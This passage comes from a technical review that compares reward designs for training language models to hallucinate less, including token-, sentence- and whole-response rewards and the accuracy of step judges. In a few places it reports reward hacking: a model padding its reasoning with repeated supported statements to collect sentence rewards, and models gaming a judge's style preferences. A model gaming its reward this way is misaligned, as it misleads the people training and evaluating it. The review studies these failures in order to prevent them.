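By the same reasoning, an informativeness score of 57.9% doesn't mean that 42% of answers lost something important. The score also counts claims without weighting them by importance. But a score far below half does suggest a real loss, and with the 0/1 reward, the 4B model scored 21.3% on RAGTruth and 23.3% on FinLLM-Eval.

### Penalties without the right balance

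BALTO depends heavily on how much credit the faithful tokens get. In one set of experiments with the 8B model, Li, Guo and colleagues kept the −1 penalty but replaced N⁻/N⁺ with a fixed reward for every faithful token. The last row repeats the result for the better whole-answer reward for comparison.

| Reward per faithful token | ConFiQA, faithful | RAGTruth, faithful | RAGTruth, informative | FinLLM-Eval, faithful | FinLLM-Eval, informative |
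|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N⁻/N⁺ (BALTO) | 97.5% | 98.4% | 71.1% | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| 0 | 91.3% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| 0.3 | 84.0% | 56.0% | 81.3% | 40.6% | 62.4% |
| 1 | 76.3% | 72.2% | 89.8% | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 94.5% | 92.0% | 73.8% | 91.7% | 51.1% |

All three fixed rewards produced less faithful answers than whole-answer GRPO on every dataset. With no reward for faithful tokens, the model also made fewer claims. With a reward of 1, the example answer would get +40 for its faithful tokens and −4 for its errors, so training would mostly reinforce what the model already writes, and the penalties would have relatively little effect. This doesn't explain why a reward of 0.3 did worse than a reward of 1 on two datasets, but that difference may be variation between runs.

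Smaller changes to the formula also lowered faithfulness. On FinLLM-Eval, halving the positive reward lowered it from 92.5% to 87.5%, and doubling the reward lowered it to 90.2%. Penalising every word of a false claim rather than only the wrong part lowered faithfulness to 82.4% and informativeness to 46.8%.

That last result is surprising because whole-answer GRPO penalizes even more correct text and still reached 91.7%. One possible explanation is that GRPO also rewards better answers in the same group, which cancels some of the misplaced penalty on words such as "total revenue declined by". BALTO gives error-free answers no credit, so it has less to offset a misplaced penalty. A method that relies on precise penalties may therefore need to locate errors more precisely than GRPO does.

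### FSPO and the direction of an update

Li and Ng (2025) introduced FSPO in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. The method starts with one advantage for the whole response, then adjusts the updates to each step's tokens based on a verdict on that step. In the version that Li, Guo and colleagues tested, the initial advantage depends on the share of correct claims. FSPO reverses the advantage's sign for faithful claims when it is negative and for hallucinated claims when it is positive.

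If a response has an advantage of −0.5, its hallucinated claims keep −0.5, but its faithful claims get +0.5. If the response has an advantage of +0.5, its hallucinated claims get −0.5. Training therefore reinforces faithful claims and penalizes hallucinated ones in both cases, which whole-response GRPO can't guarantee.

The size of the updates is less sensible. A response with an average share of correct claims for its group has an advantage of zero, so its errors get no penalty. Faithful and hallucinated tokens also get updates of equal size. For an answer with 4 hallucinated and 40 faithful tokens and an advantage of −1, the updates total −4 for the hallucinated tokens and +40 for the faithful ones. BALTO with a fixed reward of 1 has the same imbalance, and its faithfulness on RAGTruth was similar, at 72.2% compared with 73.1% for FSPO.

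Whole-answer GRPO with the same share-of-claims reward reached 92.0% on RAGTruth. On FinLLM-Eval, it reached 91.7%, compared with 59.4% for FSPO. Both methods used the same judge model, so a worse judge can't explain the difference. Finer feedback can produce a worse model if the method assigns credit badly. FSPO preserved much more content, and answers with more claims have more chances to fail the faithfulness test. But this is a poor trade-off if the main aim is to avoid hallucination.

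These results come from a rival team's implementation, and FSPO was designed for reasoning steps. FSPO also did better in some settings. On ConFiQA, for example, the 4B model was faithful in 95.8% of answers with FSPO and 88.0% with the share-of-claims reward.

### FaithRL: regenerate from the last faithful sentence

FaithRL, the sentence-scoring method of Nie and colleagues, also generates a second version of faulty reasoning without the faulty sentence, so that training can compare the results of the two.

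The classifier HHEM-2.1 checks each sentence of the reasoning against the supplied text. When it finds an unfaithful one, FaithRL cuts the response there and has the model continue from the last faithful sentence. Both versions go into the training group. If the reasoning has no unfaithful sentence, FaithRL samples another complete response to keep the group the same size.

Suppose the original response earns a reward of 0.2 and the regenerated one earns 0.8. Their shared opening gets the average reward of 0.5, and the two endings differ from it by −0.3 and +0.3. The difference in reward is thus attributed to the text after the cut, similarly to SENTINEL's pairs of sentences with a shared context. The regenerated response earned the higher reward in 83% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 66% for Qwen3-1.7B.

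FaithRL also gives explicit rewards to sentences in the reasoning. If the final answer is correct, a faithful sentence gets +1 and an unfaithful one gets −1, before any penalties for repetition. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets −1, so the sentence scores have no effect and correct sentences are penalized too.

FaithRL turns rewards into advantages by subtracting the average token reward across all responses to the question. Suppose 90% of tokens have a reward of +1 and 10% have −1. The average is 0.8, so the faithful tokens get +0.2 and the unfaithful ones get −1.8. BALTO's formula would give the same 1-to-9 ratio for these proportions. But FaithRL balances credit over the whole group, so responses without errors can also get positive credit.

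Without further penalties, the model learned to earn sentence rewards by repeating itself. In one training example, the question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model kept restating who directed each film and which awards or other films were connected with them. The text supported these statements, but repeating them didn't help answer the question. FaithRL therefore reduces the reward for a sentence that closely resembles an earlier one, and the reduction grows if the model keeps returning to the same point. It also penalises repeated phrases.

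### FaithRL against rewarding only the answer

Nie and colleagues compared FaithRL with FSPO and with a version of GRPO that rewards only a correct final answer. They trained on 8,000 questions and tested on five question-answering datasets, and the table gives averages. Faithfulness is the share of final answers that another model, Qwen3-32B, judged to agree with the text. Accuracy is an F1 score, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of the reference answer.

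| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 66.20% | 44.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Outcome-only GRPO | 77.29% | 38.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | FSPO | 69.50% | 54.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | FaithRL | 79.77% | 62.28% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 81.32% | 60.21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Outcome-only GRPO | 80.00% | 63.73% |
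| Qwen3-0.6B | FSPO | 81.69% | 61.54% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | FaithRL | 83.54% | 65.08% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 90.12% | 69.25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Outcome-only GRPO | 81.80% | 69.90% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | FSPO | 90.18% | 69.45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | FaithRL | 91.46% | 73.69% |

For the 1.5B model, FaithRL beat outcome-only GRPO by 2.5 points on faithfulness and almost 24 points on accuracy. The accuracy result needs some caution because GRPO was an unusually weak baseline, lowering accuracy from 44.87% to 38.71% even though it rewarded correct answers. With the two Qwen3 models, FaithRL's accuracy advantage was only 1.4 and 3.8 points.

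FaithRL improved faithfulness much less over the untrained Qwen3 models than over GRPO. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gain over the untrained model was 1.3 points, and most of FaithRL's 9.7-point advantage over GRPO came from GRPO making the answers less faithful. FSPO was also more faithful than outcome-only GRPO with both Qwen3 models, unlike with the 1.5B model, so its poor results in BALTO's tests don't generalize to every model.

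The reasoning improved more clearly. In the 1.5B model's responses with correct answers, the share of unfaithful reasoning sentences fell from 21.0% before training to 7.5% after FaithRL. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 8.3% to 5.4%.

An ablation suggests that the sentence scores alone weren't enough for these results. Without regeneration, the 1.5B model's answer faithfulness fell to 67.19%, about 10 points below outcome-only GRPO and only 1 point above the untrained model. Accuracy was still 54.31%, so the rest of the reward did help in other ways. The team didn't test regeneration with a reward only for the final answer. If that worked nearly as well, regeneration would explain most of FaithRL's advantage, and scoring each sentence would add little.

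### The case for an all-or-nothing reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue for a much simpler reward. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the response and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. They train with ordinary GRPO.

Before training, the system collects up to ten web pages for each question. During training, it retrieves the eight passages most relevant to a response, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole response against them in one pass. This is two to four times faster than extracting claims and checking them separately.

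Chen and colleagues call the 0/1 reward a "cleaner, less noisy training signal" than a continuous score. They argue that a model can raise a continuous score by changing its style, for example by adding irrelevant facts or replacing details with obvious generalities. Errors in claim extraction can also change the score. A 0/1 reward gives no partial credit for such changes. It also works for short questions, where "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns 1, the same as a correct answer.

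The KL penalty matters to this argument because it preserves the model's tendency to make correct statements while the reward makes incorrect ones less likely. Ideally, the model still answers when it would be correct and abstains otherwise.

The team compared the binary reward with VeriScore, which extracts claims and rewards the share that the documents support. The table shows the share of incorrect claims in long responses and the share of wrong answers to short questions that the model could decline to answer. The next column gives the average score on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding. One of the ten, AlpacaEval, uses a language model to judge general response quality.

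| Model | Reward | Incorrect claims, long responses | Wrong answers, short questions | Average of ten other tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.2% | 68.7% | 58.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 57.5 | 38.4 |
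| Qwen3-4B | Binary | 37.7% | 41.9% | 58.2 | 43.0 |

The binary reward reduced hallucination more than VeriScore in both models and mostly preserved other skills. For the 8B model, its advantage was only 3 points in long responses but much larger on short questions, because the model learned to abstain. After training, the 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about facts. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%.

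The long responses also lost little correct content. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. This is good evidence that a whole-response penalty doesn't always suppress true and false statements equally.

Chen and colleagues stopped training when any of the general benchmarks fell by more than 10%. They therefore used these benchmarks to help choose which model to keep, so the scores are not fully independent evidence about other skills. The reported VeriScore version of the 8B model had still fallen by 23% on AlpacaEval, so the stopping rule doesn't seem to have limited losses equally in both models.

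### Is a binary reward better than a continuous one?

Unlike the binary reward, VeriScore gives partial credit. It also checks claims separately and requires support for each, while the binary reward checks the complete response and penalizes only contradictions. If none of the retrieved documents mentions a person's birthplace, an invented birthplace lowers the VeriScore reward but doesn't affect the binary one.

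Chen and colleagues tested some of these differences separately. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict encouraged the model to include facts that were less relevant. Having the whole-response judge score from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the judge's preferences for certain styles. Converting VeriScore to 0 or 1 also reduced general quality, but any response scoring above 0.5 received a 1. A response with six correct claims out of ten would get full reward, so this didn't test the all-or-nothing standard.

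BALTO's experiments also tested both a 0/1 reward and a share-of-claims reward with plain GRPO. The share-of-claims reward produced more faithful responses in four of the six Qwen settings and more informative ones in five. Unlike the binary reward Chen and colleagues used, BALTO's 0/1 reward also counted unsupported claims as errors. A binary reward may work better when it penalises only clear contradictions, but neither paper isolates that difference.

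The binary reward and VeriScore both score the whole response with one number, although VeriScore calculates its number from separate claims. These results therefore favour one whole-response reward over another, but don't show how either would compare with local penalties on the incorrect words.

### Rewards for what an answer should include

Chen and colleagues saw the effect of the incentive to write less when they weakened the KL penalty. The model wrote short, uninformative answers and did worse on AlpacaEval. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

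Wang and colleagues tested several rewards, including one similar to the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, which they don't discuss. It gives 1 only if an answer has no unsupported or contradictory sentences. In early runs with an 8B DeepSeek model, this reward made responses shrink sharply within a few training steps, so the team had to add a penalty for answers that were too short to judge.

They also trained models with the checklists, or rubrics, that they had built to measure missing content. Their combined reward is

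$$r = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,P$$

G is the 0/1 grounding reward, C is the rubric score, and P is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. Without the preference bonus, an answer that has no errors but covers only half the required points has a C of 0.4 and gets a reward of 0.66. An answer that covers all the required points but none of the optional ones gets 0.82 if it has no errors and 0.32 if it has one. An error therefore still lowers the reward by 0.5, but covering the other half of the required points now raises it by 0.16.

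| Model | Reward | Answers with full support | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Grounding only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
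| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Grounding only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Rubric only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |

The grounding-only reward produced the most reliable answers but made them less thorough and worsened creative writing, which wasn't part of the training. Rewarding only coverage had the opposite effect. Combining the rewards improved every quality measure over both untrained models but lost much of the gain in grounding.

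The loss of coverage in Qwen3-4B is less certain than the average suggests. One of the four benchmarks asks for biographies without supplying a reference text. Coverage on it fell from about 39% to below 5% in every trained version, even with the rubric-only reward, so strict grounding can't be the main reason. Without that benchmark, grounding-only training lowered average coverage from 48% to 43%, a drop of about 5 points instead of 12.5. For the DeepSeek model, the loss is still large without it, from 47% to 29%, so the warning about thin answers still holds.

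These results don't necessarily conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that the number of correct claims stayed nearly constant. A reward that requires support for every sentence encourages more omissions than one that penalises only contradictions, and the KL penalty and stopping rule also limited how far Chen and colleagues' models could change. An all-or-nothing reward seems workable for detailed answers if something else preserves their content.

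The rubric reward is also a single number for the whole response. It reduces the incentive to omit content without assigning credit to individual sentences, so improving the reward and scoring smaller units are partly alternative ways to fix the same problem.

### Separating the unit, the judge and the task

Newer methods add more kinds of judge. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a frozen model's internal activations, to score spans of text that name entities. Corpus-grounded process rewards, also from 2026, score individual steps against a collection of documents. If such a method beats a whole-response reward from a different judge, the improvement could come as easily from better judgements as from scoring smaller units.

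The same question applies to the main comparisons so far:

| Comparison | Unit that gets the credit | Judgement behind the reward | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO and GRPO with the share of correct claims | Tokens against the whole response | Same judge model and claim checks, with error locations added for BALTO | Answering from supplied documents |
| FaithRL and outcome-only GRPO | Mostly sentences against the whole response | FaithRL adds checks on the reasoning | Reasoning from supplied text |
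| Binary reward and VeriScore | The whole response in both | Same judge model, but a different procedure and standard for errors | Answering from memory |
| Combined rubric reward and grounding only | The whole response in both | The combined reward adds coverage and preference | Answering with and without supplied documents |

Only the first comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the reward unit, and even there, BALTO also stops comparing answers within a group. A useful control would apply BALTO's penalties to the same wrong tokens but also give credit to error-free answers, as GRPO does. FaithRL changes both the unit and the information in the reward, so we can't tell from its advantage over outcome-only GRPO how much sentence-level credit contributes.

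The task may also determine which approach works better. When a financial report is in the prompt, the model can replace a wrong "11.4%" with the correct figure, and a penalty on those few tokens is well suited to teaching this. When a model answers from memory, it may not know the correct figure. Penalizing one wrong number could then make another wrong number more likely, and the better response may be to leave the claim out or admit uncertainty.

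A binary reward can favour an abstention over a response with a wrong number. BALTO gives an abstention a score of zero because it contains no hallucinated claims, so BALTO encourages abstention only indirectly, by making wrong answers less likely. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest extending BALTO to questions without supplied documents by retrieving evidence for each claim, but they haven't tested whether local penalties would still have an advantage there.

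## How accurate step judgements must be before they can drive training

The accuracy a judge needs depends on how often the model hallucinates. When most sentences are true, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate wrongly penalizes many true sentences, and in the one direct test these penalties did more damage than missed errors.

### False alarms in mostly true text

Suppose 10 of 100 sentences are hallucinated, and a judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the 90 true ones. On average it flags 9 hallucinated sentences and 4.5 true ones, so a third of its flags are wrong, even though it judges 94.5% of all the sentences correctly.

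The same judge makes mistakes on most long answers. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one sentence in a clean 20-sentence answer is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. A 0/1 reward would then treat most clean answers as hallucinated. It would still favour clean answers on average, because 36% of them would pass, compared with about 4% of answers containing one hallucinated sentence.

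In practice, a judge's errors often cluster within answers, which helps an all-or-nothing reward because fewer clean answers are wrongly rejected. For example, a judge that misreads a photograph may reject several true sentences about it. If a judge rejects half the sentences in a tenth of the clean answers and none in the rest, its overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but at least 90% of clean answers pass.

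A mistake the judge repeats across answers is more harmful than an independent one. If the judge misses the bicycle in the park photograph, it will reject the true sentence about the bicycle in every description. More samples won't cancel this error, and training will teach the model to leave the bicycle out. Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict would cut independent false alarms from 5% to 0.7%, but it wouldn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

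### BALTO's noise test

Li, Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of error by corrupting the labels that BALTO, their token-level method, uses in training. In one run they removed the penalty from a random 20% of hallucinated tokens, and in another they marked a random 20% of faithful tokens as hallucinated. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on financial questions, with the better whole-answer reward for comparison. The combined score is faithfulness multiplied by informativeness.

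| Training | Faithful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6% |
| BALTO, 20% of hallucinated tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7% |
| BALTO, 20% of faithful tokens mislabelled | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2% |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 91.7% | 51.1% | 46.9% |

The missed errors lowered the combined score by 9%, and the false alarms by 38%. With the missed errors, BALTO still had a slightly better combined score than whole-answer GRPO, though its answers were less often faithful. With the false alarms, BALTO did worse than GRPO on all three measures. In this setting, token-level penalties therefore lose their advantage at some false-alarm rate below 20%. However, GRPO had no added noise, and the same mistakes might have hurt it too.

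False alarms do more harm than missed errors, partly because there are more faithful tokens to mislabel. In an answer with 4 hallucinated tokens and 40 faithful ones, missing 20% of the hallucinated tokens removes less than one penalty on average, while mislabelling 20% of the faithful ones adds eight. With those eight added, two-thirds of the penalties fall on faithful tokens. BALTO also balances penalties with rewards, so the reward for each of the other 32 faithful tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.375. False alarms also penalise answers without errors, which BALTO would normally leave alone.

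Random false alarms don't change the average credit for true text, though. Eight faithful tokens at −1 and 32 at +0.375 still average +0.1, so the mislabelling adds noise but no bias, ignoring clipping, which limits the size of each update. The noise alone apparently lowered faithfulness by 16 points. Systematic false alarms, such as the one about the bicycle, could do more harm at the same rate because they don't average out.

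### Precision falls as the model improves

BALTO's ordinary labels also contain errors. In the team's human check, the judge extracted 88.8% of the claims it should have checked, caught 92.4% of the hallucinations with a precision of 81.3%, and marked 89.8% of the wrong tokens in the false claims it had correctly identified. If errors in extracting claims, catching hallucinations and marking tokens are independent, about 74% of hallucinated tokens get a penalty.

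A judge with 81.3% precision raises far fewer false alarms than the 20% in the noise test. Its 18.7% error is a share of the claims it flags, whereas the noise test mislabelled 20% of all faithful tokens. If 10% of claims are false, a judge with these results wrongly flags only about 2.4% of the true ones.

That precision will fall if training works. Suppose the share of false claims drops from 10% to 2% and the judge stays the same. It still flags 2.4% of true claims, but there are far fewer false ones to catch, so its precision falls to 44%. A judge that was good enough at the start of training could therefore be penalizing more true claims than false ones by the end.

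### ProcessBench and VisualProcessBench

The best-known measurements of step judges come from mathematics. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A judge has to find that step or recognise that the solution is correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on faulty and correct solutions.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 73.5% over the benchmark's four sets of problems, while GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, averaged 61.9%. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) also ranks Qwen2.5-Math-PRM first overall among the models it compares. Current judges may score higher, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Xie and colleagues include no newer general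 model.

The average hides a substantial rate of false alarms. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found the first error in 55.2% of faulty solutions but rejected 17% of correct ones. On GSM8K, the easiest set, it rejected only 3.6% of correct solutions. A false-alarm rate measured on easy material may therefore greatly understate the rate on the material used in training.

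VisualProcessBench, introduced in *VisualPRM* (2025), does the same for questions with images. The task is to find every wrong step, because newer models sometimes correct their own mistakes. University-educated annotators were given the image, the question and the correct answer, and labelled each step as correct, incorrect or neutral.

*Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that training a 3-billion-parameter model as a step judge raised its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps) on this benchmark by 16%, making it about as good as GPT-4o. Such judges can still be unreliable on unfamiliar problems. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one on questions with images. They found that its prediction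 errors were substantially larger on Geometry3K, a geometry dataset held out of training, than on new examples from a dataset used in training.

### ViLBench: do step scores pick better answers about images?

Finding wrong steps and picking good answers are different tests. *VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had seven vision-language models choose among up to 16 of GPT-4o's answers to each question. The models scored every step from 1 to 5. One version of the selection used the scores of all the steps, and the other used only the last step's score as an outcome score.

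On four of the five benchmarks, choosing answers by outcome score worked slightly better than choosing them by step scores, by 0.3 points on average. These four contain mostly formal reasoning and mathematics, where step scores were supposed to help most. On RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs, step scores did better by 1.7 points. Averaging the last two steps, a compromise between the two methods, worked best on the two benchmarks where the team tried it, beating the outcome score by 0.41 and 0.57 points.

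The MathVerse results are more directly relevant to hallucination because the benchmark separates questions that depend mainly on text from those that depend mainly on the image. On the text questions, GPT-4o's default answers were right 58.9% of the time. Choosing answers by outcome scores raised this to 62.2%, and choosing by step scores raised it to 62.0%. On the image questions, both methods lowered accuracy, from 51.0% to 49.0% with outcome scores and to 48.9% with step scores.

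Tu and colleagues built ViLBench from 600 examples on which six of the models had done well with step scores and worse with outcome scores. Step scores beat outcome scores by 3.0 points for GPT-4o's answers, but by only 0.9, 0.3 and 0 points for the answers of three other models. GPT-4o had also written the answers used to select the examples, so selection probably explains much of its 3-point gain. ViLBench is useful for comparing step judges, but it can't show that step scores are better in general.

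### What carries over from mathematics

False alarms have the same effects when the steps are parts of an image description, because those effects depend only on the number of steps and how many are wrong. The measured accuracies may not be used the same way, because a judge of descriptions has to check them against the picture. VisualProcessBench includes images, but its questions come from reasoning benchmarks such as MMMU and MathVision, so a judge could follow the arguments well and still misread photographs.

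ProcessBench also stops at the first error, so it would miss a second, unrelated mistake in a description. The closest evidence for descriptions is *HalluScope*'s phrase-marking test, where every judge scored below 50%, partly because of where the marked passages began and ended.

### Where step labels come from

Human labels are the most trusted, but they are expensive and sometimes wrong, as the errors in POPE's labels show. Labelling rules can also cause errors. If annotators mark every step after the first mistake as incorrect, they will mislabel any later steps that are correct, and a judge trained on those labels will learn to do the same.

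Prompting a model to label the steps is much cheaper, but a model that answers questions well doesn't necessarily judge well. In Tu and colleagues' comparison of seven models, GPT-4o was the strongest at answering questions but one of the weaker judges, possibly because it tended to rate answers too generously. Overly generous ratings mostly lead to missed hallucinations.

The third source is sampled continuations, where a step's label depends on how many attempts to finish the solution from there reach the correct answer. A "soft" label is the share of attempts that succeed, while a "hard" label marks the step as correct if at least one does.

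Sampling several attempts to finish a problem from a given step measures whether the model can still succeed from that point, which isn't the same as whether the step is right. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model notices and recovers in 20% of attempts. With eight attempts and a hard label, which counts a step as correct if any attempt succeeds, the wrong step has a 1 − 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or 83%, chance of counting as correct. Now suppose a step is right, but the rest of the problem is so difficult that only 5% of attempts succeed. The chance that all eight fail is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, so the correct step counts as wrong 66% of the time.

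Xie and colleagues found that hard labels from seven generating models agreed with human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Neither stronger models nor more samples solved the problem. The team then used a language model to find continuations that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. Agreement rose to 66.7% to 71.0%, depending on the generator and the judge.

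They also used the step model to correct its own training labels. After each round, they replaced a step's label with the model's score if the two differed by more than a set threshold. This assumes that a large difference usually means the label is wrong, which is reasonable only if most labels are already right. If the labels share a systematic error, the model may learn it, and its scores would then be too close to the wrong labels to trigger a correction.

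The next table shows the effect of both corrections. ProcessBench measures how well the model locates errors. The last column gives final-answer accuracy when the model picks the best of eight solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Step model | ProcessBench | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hard labels | 30.4% | 71.5% |
| Self-corrections removed | 44.3% | 74.7% |
| Labels also revised by the model | 57.4% | 75.9% |
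| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| No step model, one answer | – | 72.7% |
| No step model, majority vote | – | 75.8% |

Using the model trained on the original labels to choose among answers gave worse results than taking one answer without sampling. Correcting the labels fixed this, but even the best step model only narrowly beat a majority vote among the eight answers, despite being far better at locating errors. Better labels may help more with descriptions, which have no single final answer to vote on, though this experiment can't confirm that.

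Labels from continuations also depend on who writes the continuations. Qiao and colleagues divide the error in a step score into two parts:

$$r(c) - q_2(c) = \big[r(c) - q_1(c)\big] + \big[q_1(c) - q_2(c)\big]$$

Here r(c) is the predicted reward for the solution so far, q<sub>1</sub> is the chance of success for the model that produced the labels, and q<sub>2</sub> is the chance for the model that will use them. If the first model finishes correctly half the time and the second an eighth of the time, a step model that has learned its labels perfectly still overestimates the second model's chances by 37.5 percentage points. The team found this kind of overestimate when labels came from a stronger model, and it was larger on unfamiliar problems. Direct checks of truth avoid this second error, because whether a sentence matches a photograph doesn't depend on who wrote it.

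### Learning step scores from whole-response labels

A step model can also learn from labels for complete responses. In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model so that βh(y), where h is the log-ratio from DPO, predicts whether the whole response is correct. Because h(y) is the sum of the steps' log-ratios, each step's share of the reward is r<sub>i</sub> = βh(s<sub>i</sub>).

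With β at 0.05, an unlabelled sentence gets a reward of +0.2 if its log-ratio is 4 and −0.3 if its log-ratio is −6.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the rewards up to step t add up to a kind of average of the final reward over all possible continuations:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\Big]$$

The average is over the ways the reference model could complete a response from its first t steps. It always lies between the soft and hard estimates from sampled continuations, but requires no sampling. Sampling eight continuations at each of ten steps would require 80 extra responses per problem, and the team estimates that collecting labels by sampling takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome model.

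The equation holds for any pair of language models, trained or not, because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1. It shows that the step scores are consistent with the response score, but not that a low-scoring step is the one that is wrong.

The experiments fit this distinction. Yuan and colleagues' model was better at choosing among complete solutions than their version of a model trained on sampled step labels, and adding those labels didn't improve it. It was much weaker at locating errors. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model from two starting points, and the resulting models averaged 30.9% and 32.5% on ProcessBench.

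Their own method starts from the idea that a solution is wrong if any part of it is wrong. The model estimates, after each step, the probability p<sub>t</sub> that the solution so far contains an error. A weighted average combines these into one prediction for the whole solution, with more weight on the higher probabilities:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

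If the third of four steps is wrong and the model's estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, an ordinary average gives 0.5. The weighted average gives 0.65 when α is 1 and 0.89 when α is 0.2. Training compares only this combined number with the label for the whole solution, but to predict that label accurately across many solutions, the model has to learn which steps tend to appear in failed ones.

Taking the highest estimate didn't work. The last estimate covers the complete solution, so the model learned to make a useful prediction at the last step and gave meaningless values at all the others. The weighted average prevents this by giving every step some influence.

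The method averaged 37.6% and 40.2% on ProcessBench from the same two starting points, the highest among the methods that learn from final answers. But the team chose α using one of the benchmark's four sets. Without that set, the method's lead over the next-best method from the second starting point shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0.

Correct final answers are also an unreliable sign of correct steps. In *ProcessBench*, 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with a correct answer contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% for Omni-MATH. In a separate experiment, Jia, Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by using human step labels to label each whole solution according to whether any step was wrong. With these cleaner labels and a well-chosen α, their method performed almost as well as a model trained on the step labels themselves.

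That result is encouraging for hallucination, because whether a description contains an error is also a label on the whole response. A reliable whole-response judge might therefore be enough to train a step judge. But the method assumes that everything after an error is also wrong, so a version for descriptions would have to estimate each sentence separately, which none of these experiments tested.

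### Long outputs and noisy labels

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against assuming that step scores are better. The study compared two kinds of outcome model and two kinds of step model under the same conditions. In each pair, one model gave a score directly and the other wrote out its checks before reaching a verdict.

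The direct step model did better than the direct outcome model in mathematics, where the step labels came from humans. The two were about equal across 14 subject areas, where the step labels came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Among the models that wrote out their checks, the outcome model gave the best results overall and the step model wasn't competitive.

Lee and colleagues give two reasons, length and label noise. Each extra step is another chance for a wrong verdict, and a model that stops at the first apparent mistake can't reward a chain of reasoning that later corrects itself. When the team added simulated noise to the mathematical labels, the direct step model was particularly sensitive to it, while the outcome model that wrote out its checks held up well.

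Filtering the training data made the length problem worse. The team kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the labels. An outcome check has one verdict to match, but a step check has to match every label up to the first error. If each verdict has a 95% chance of matching, a 5-step check is kept 77% of the time and a 20-step check 36% of the time. The filtered data for the 14 subjects contained 171,780 outcome checks and 94,156 step checks, and the step model was trained on too few long examples.

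The outcome models' labels came from an answer key, while the step labels came from another model, so the comparison was between clean labels for whole responses and noisy labels for individual steps. The outcome models would lose this advantage in work on hallucination, because a long description has no answer key and labelling the whole response also requires a fallible judge. Self-correction also matters less there, since a false sentence remains false even if the rest of the description is accurate. The warning about length still applies fully.

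### When the model judges itself

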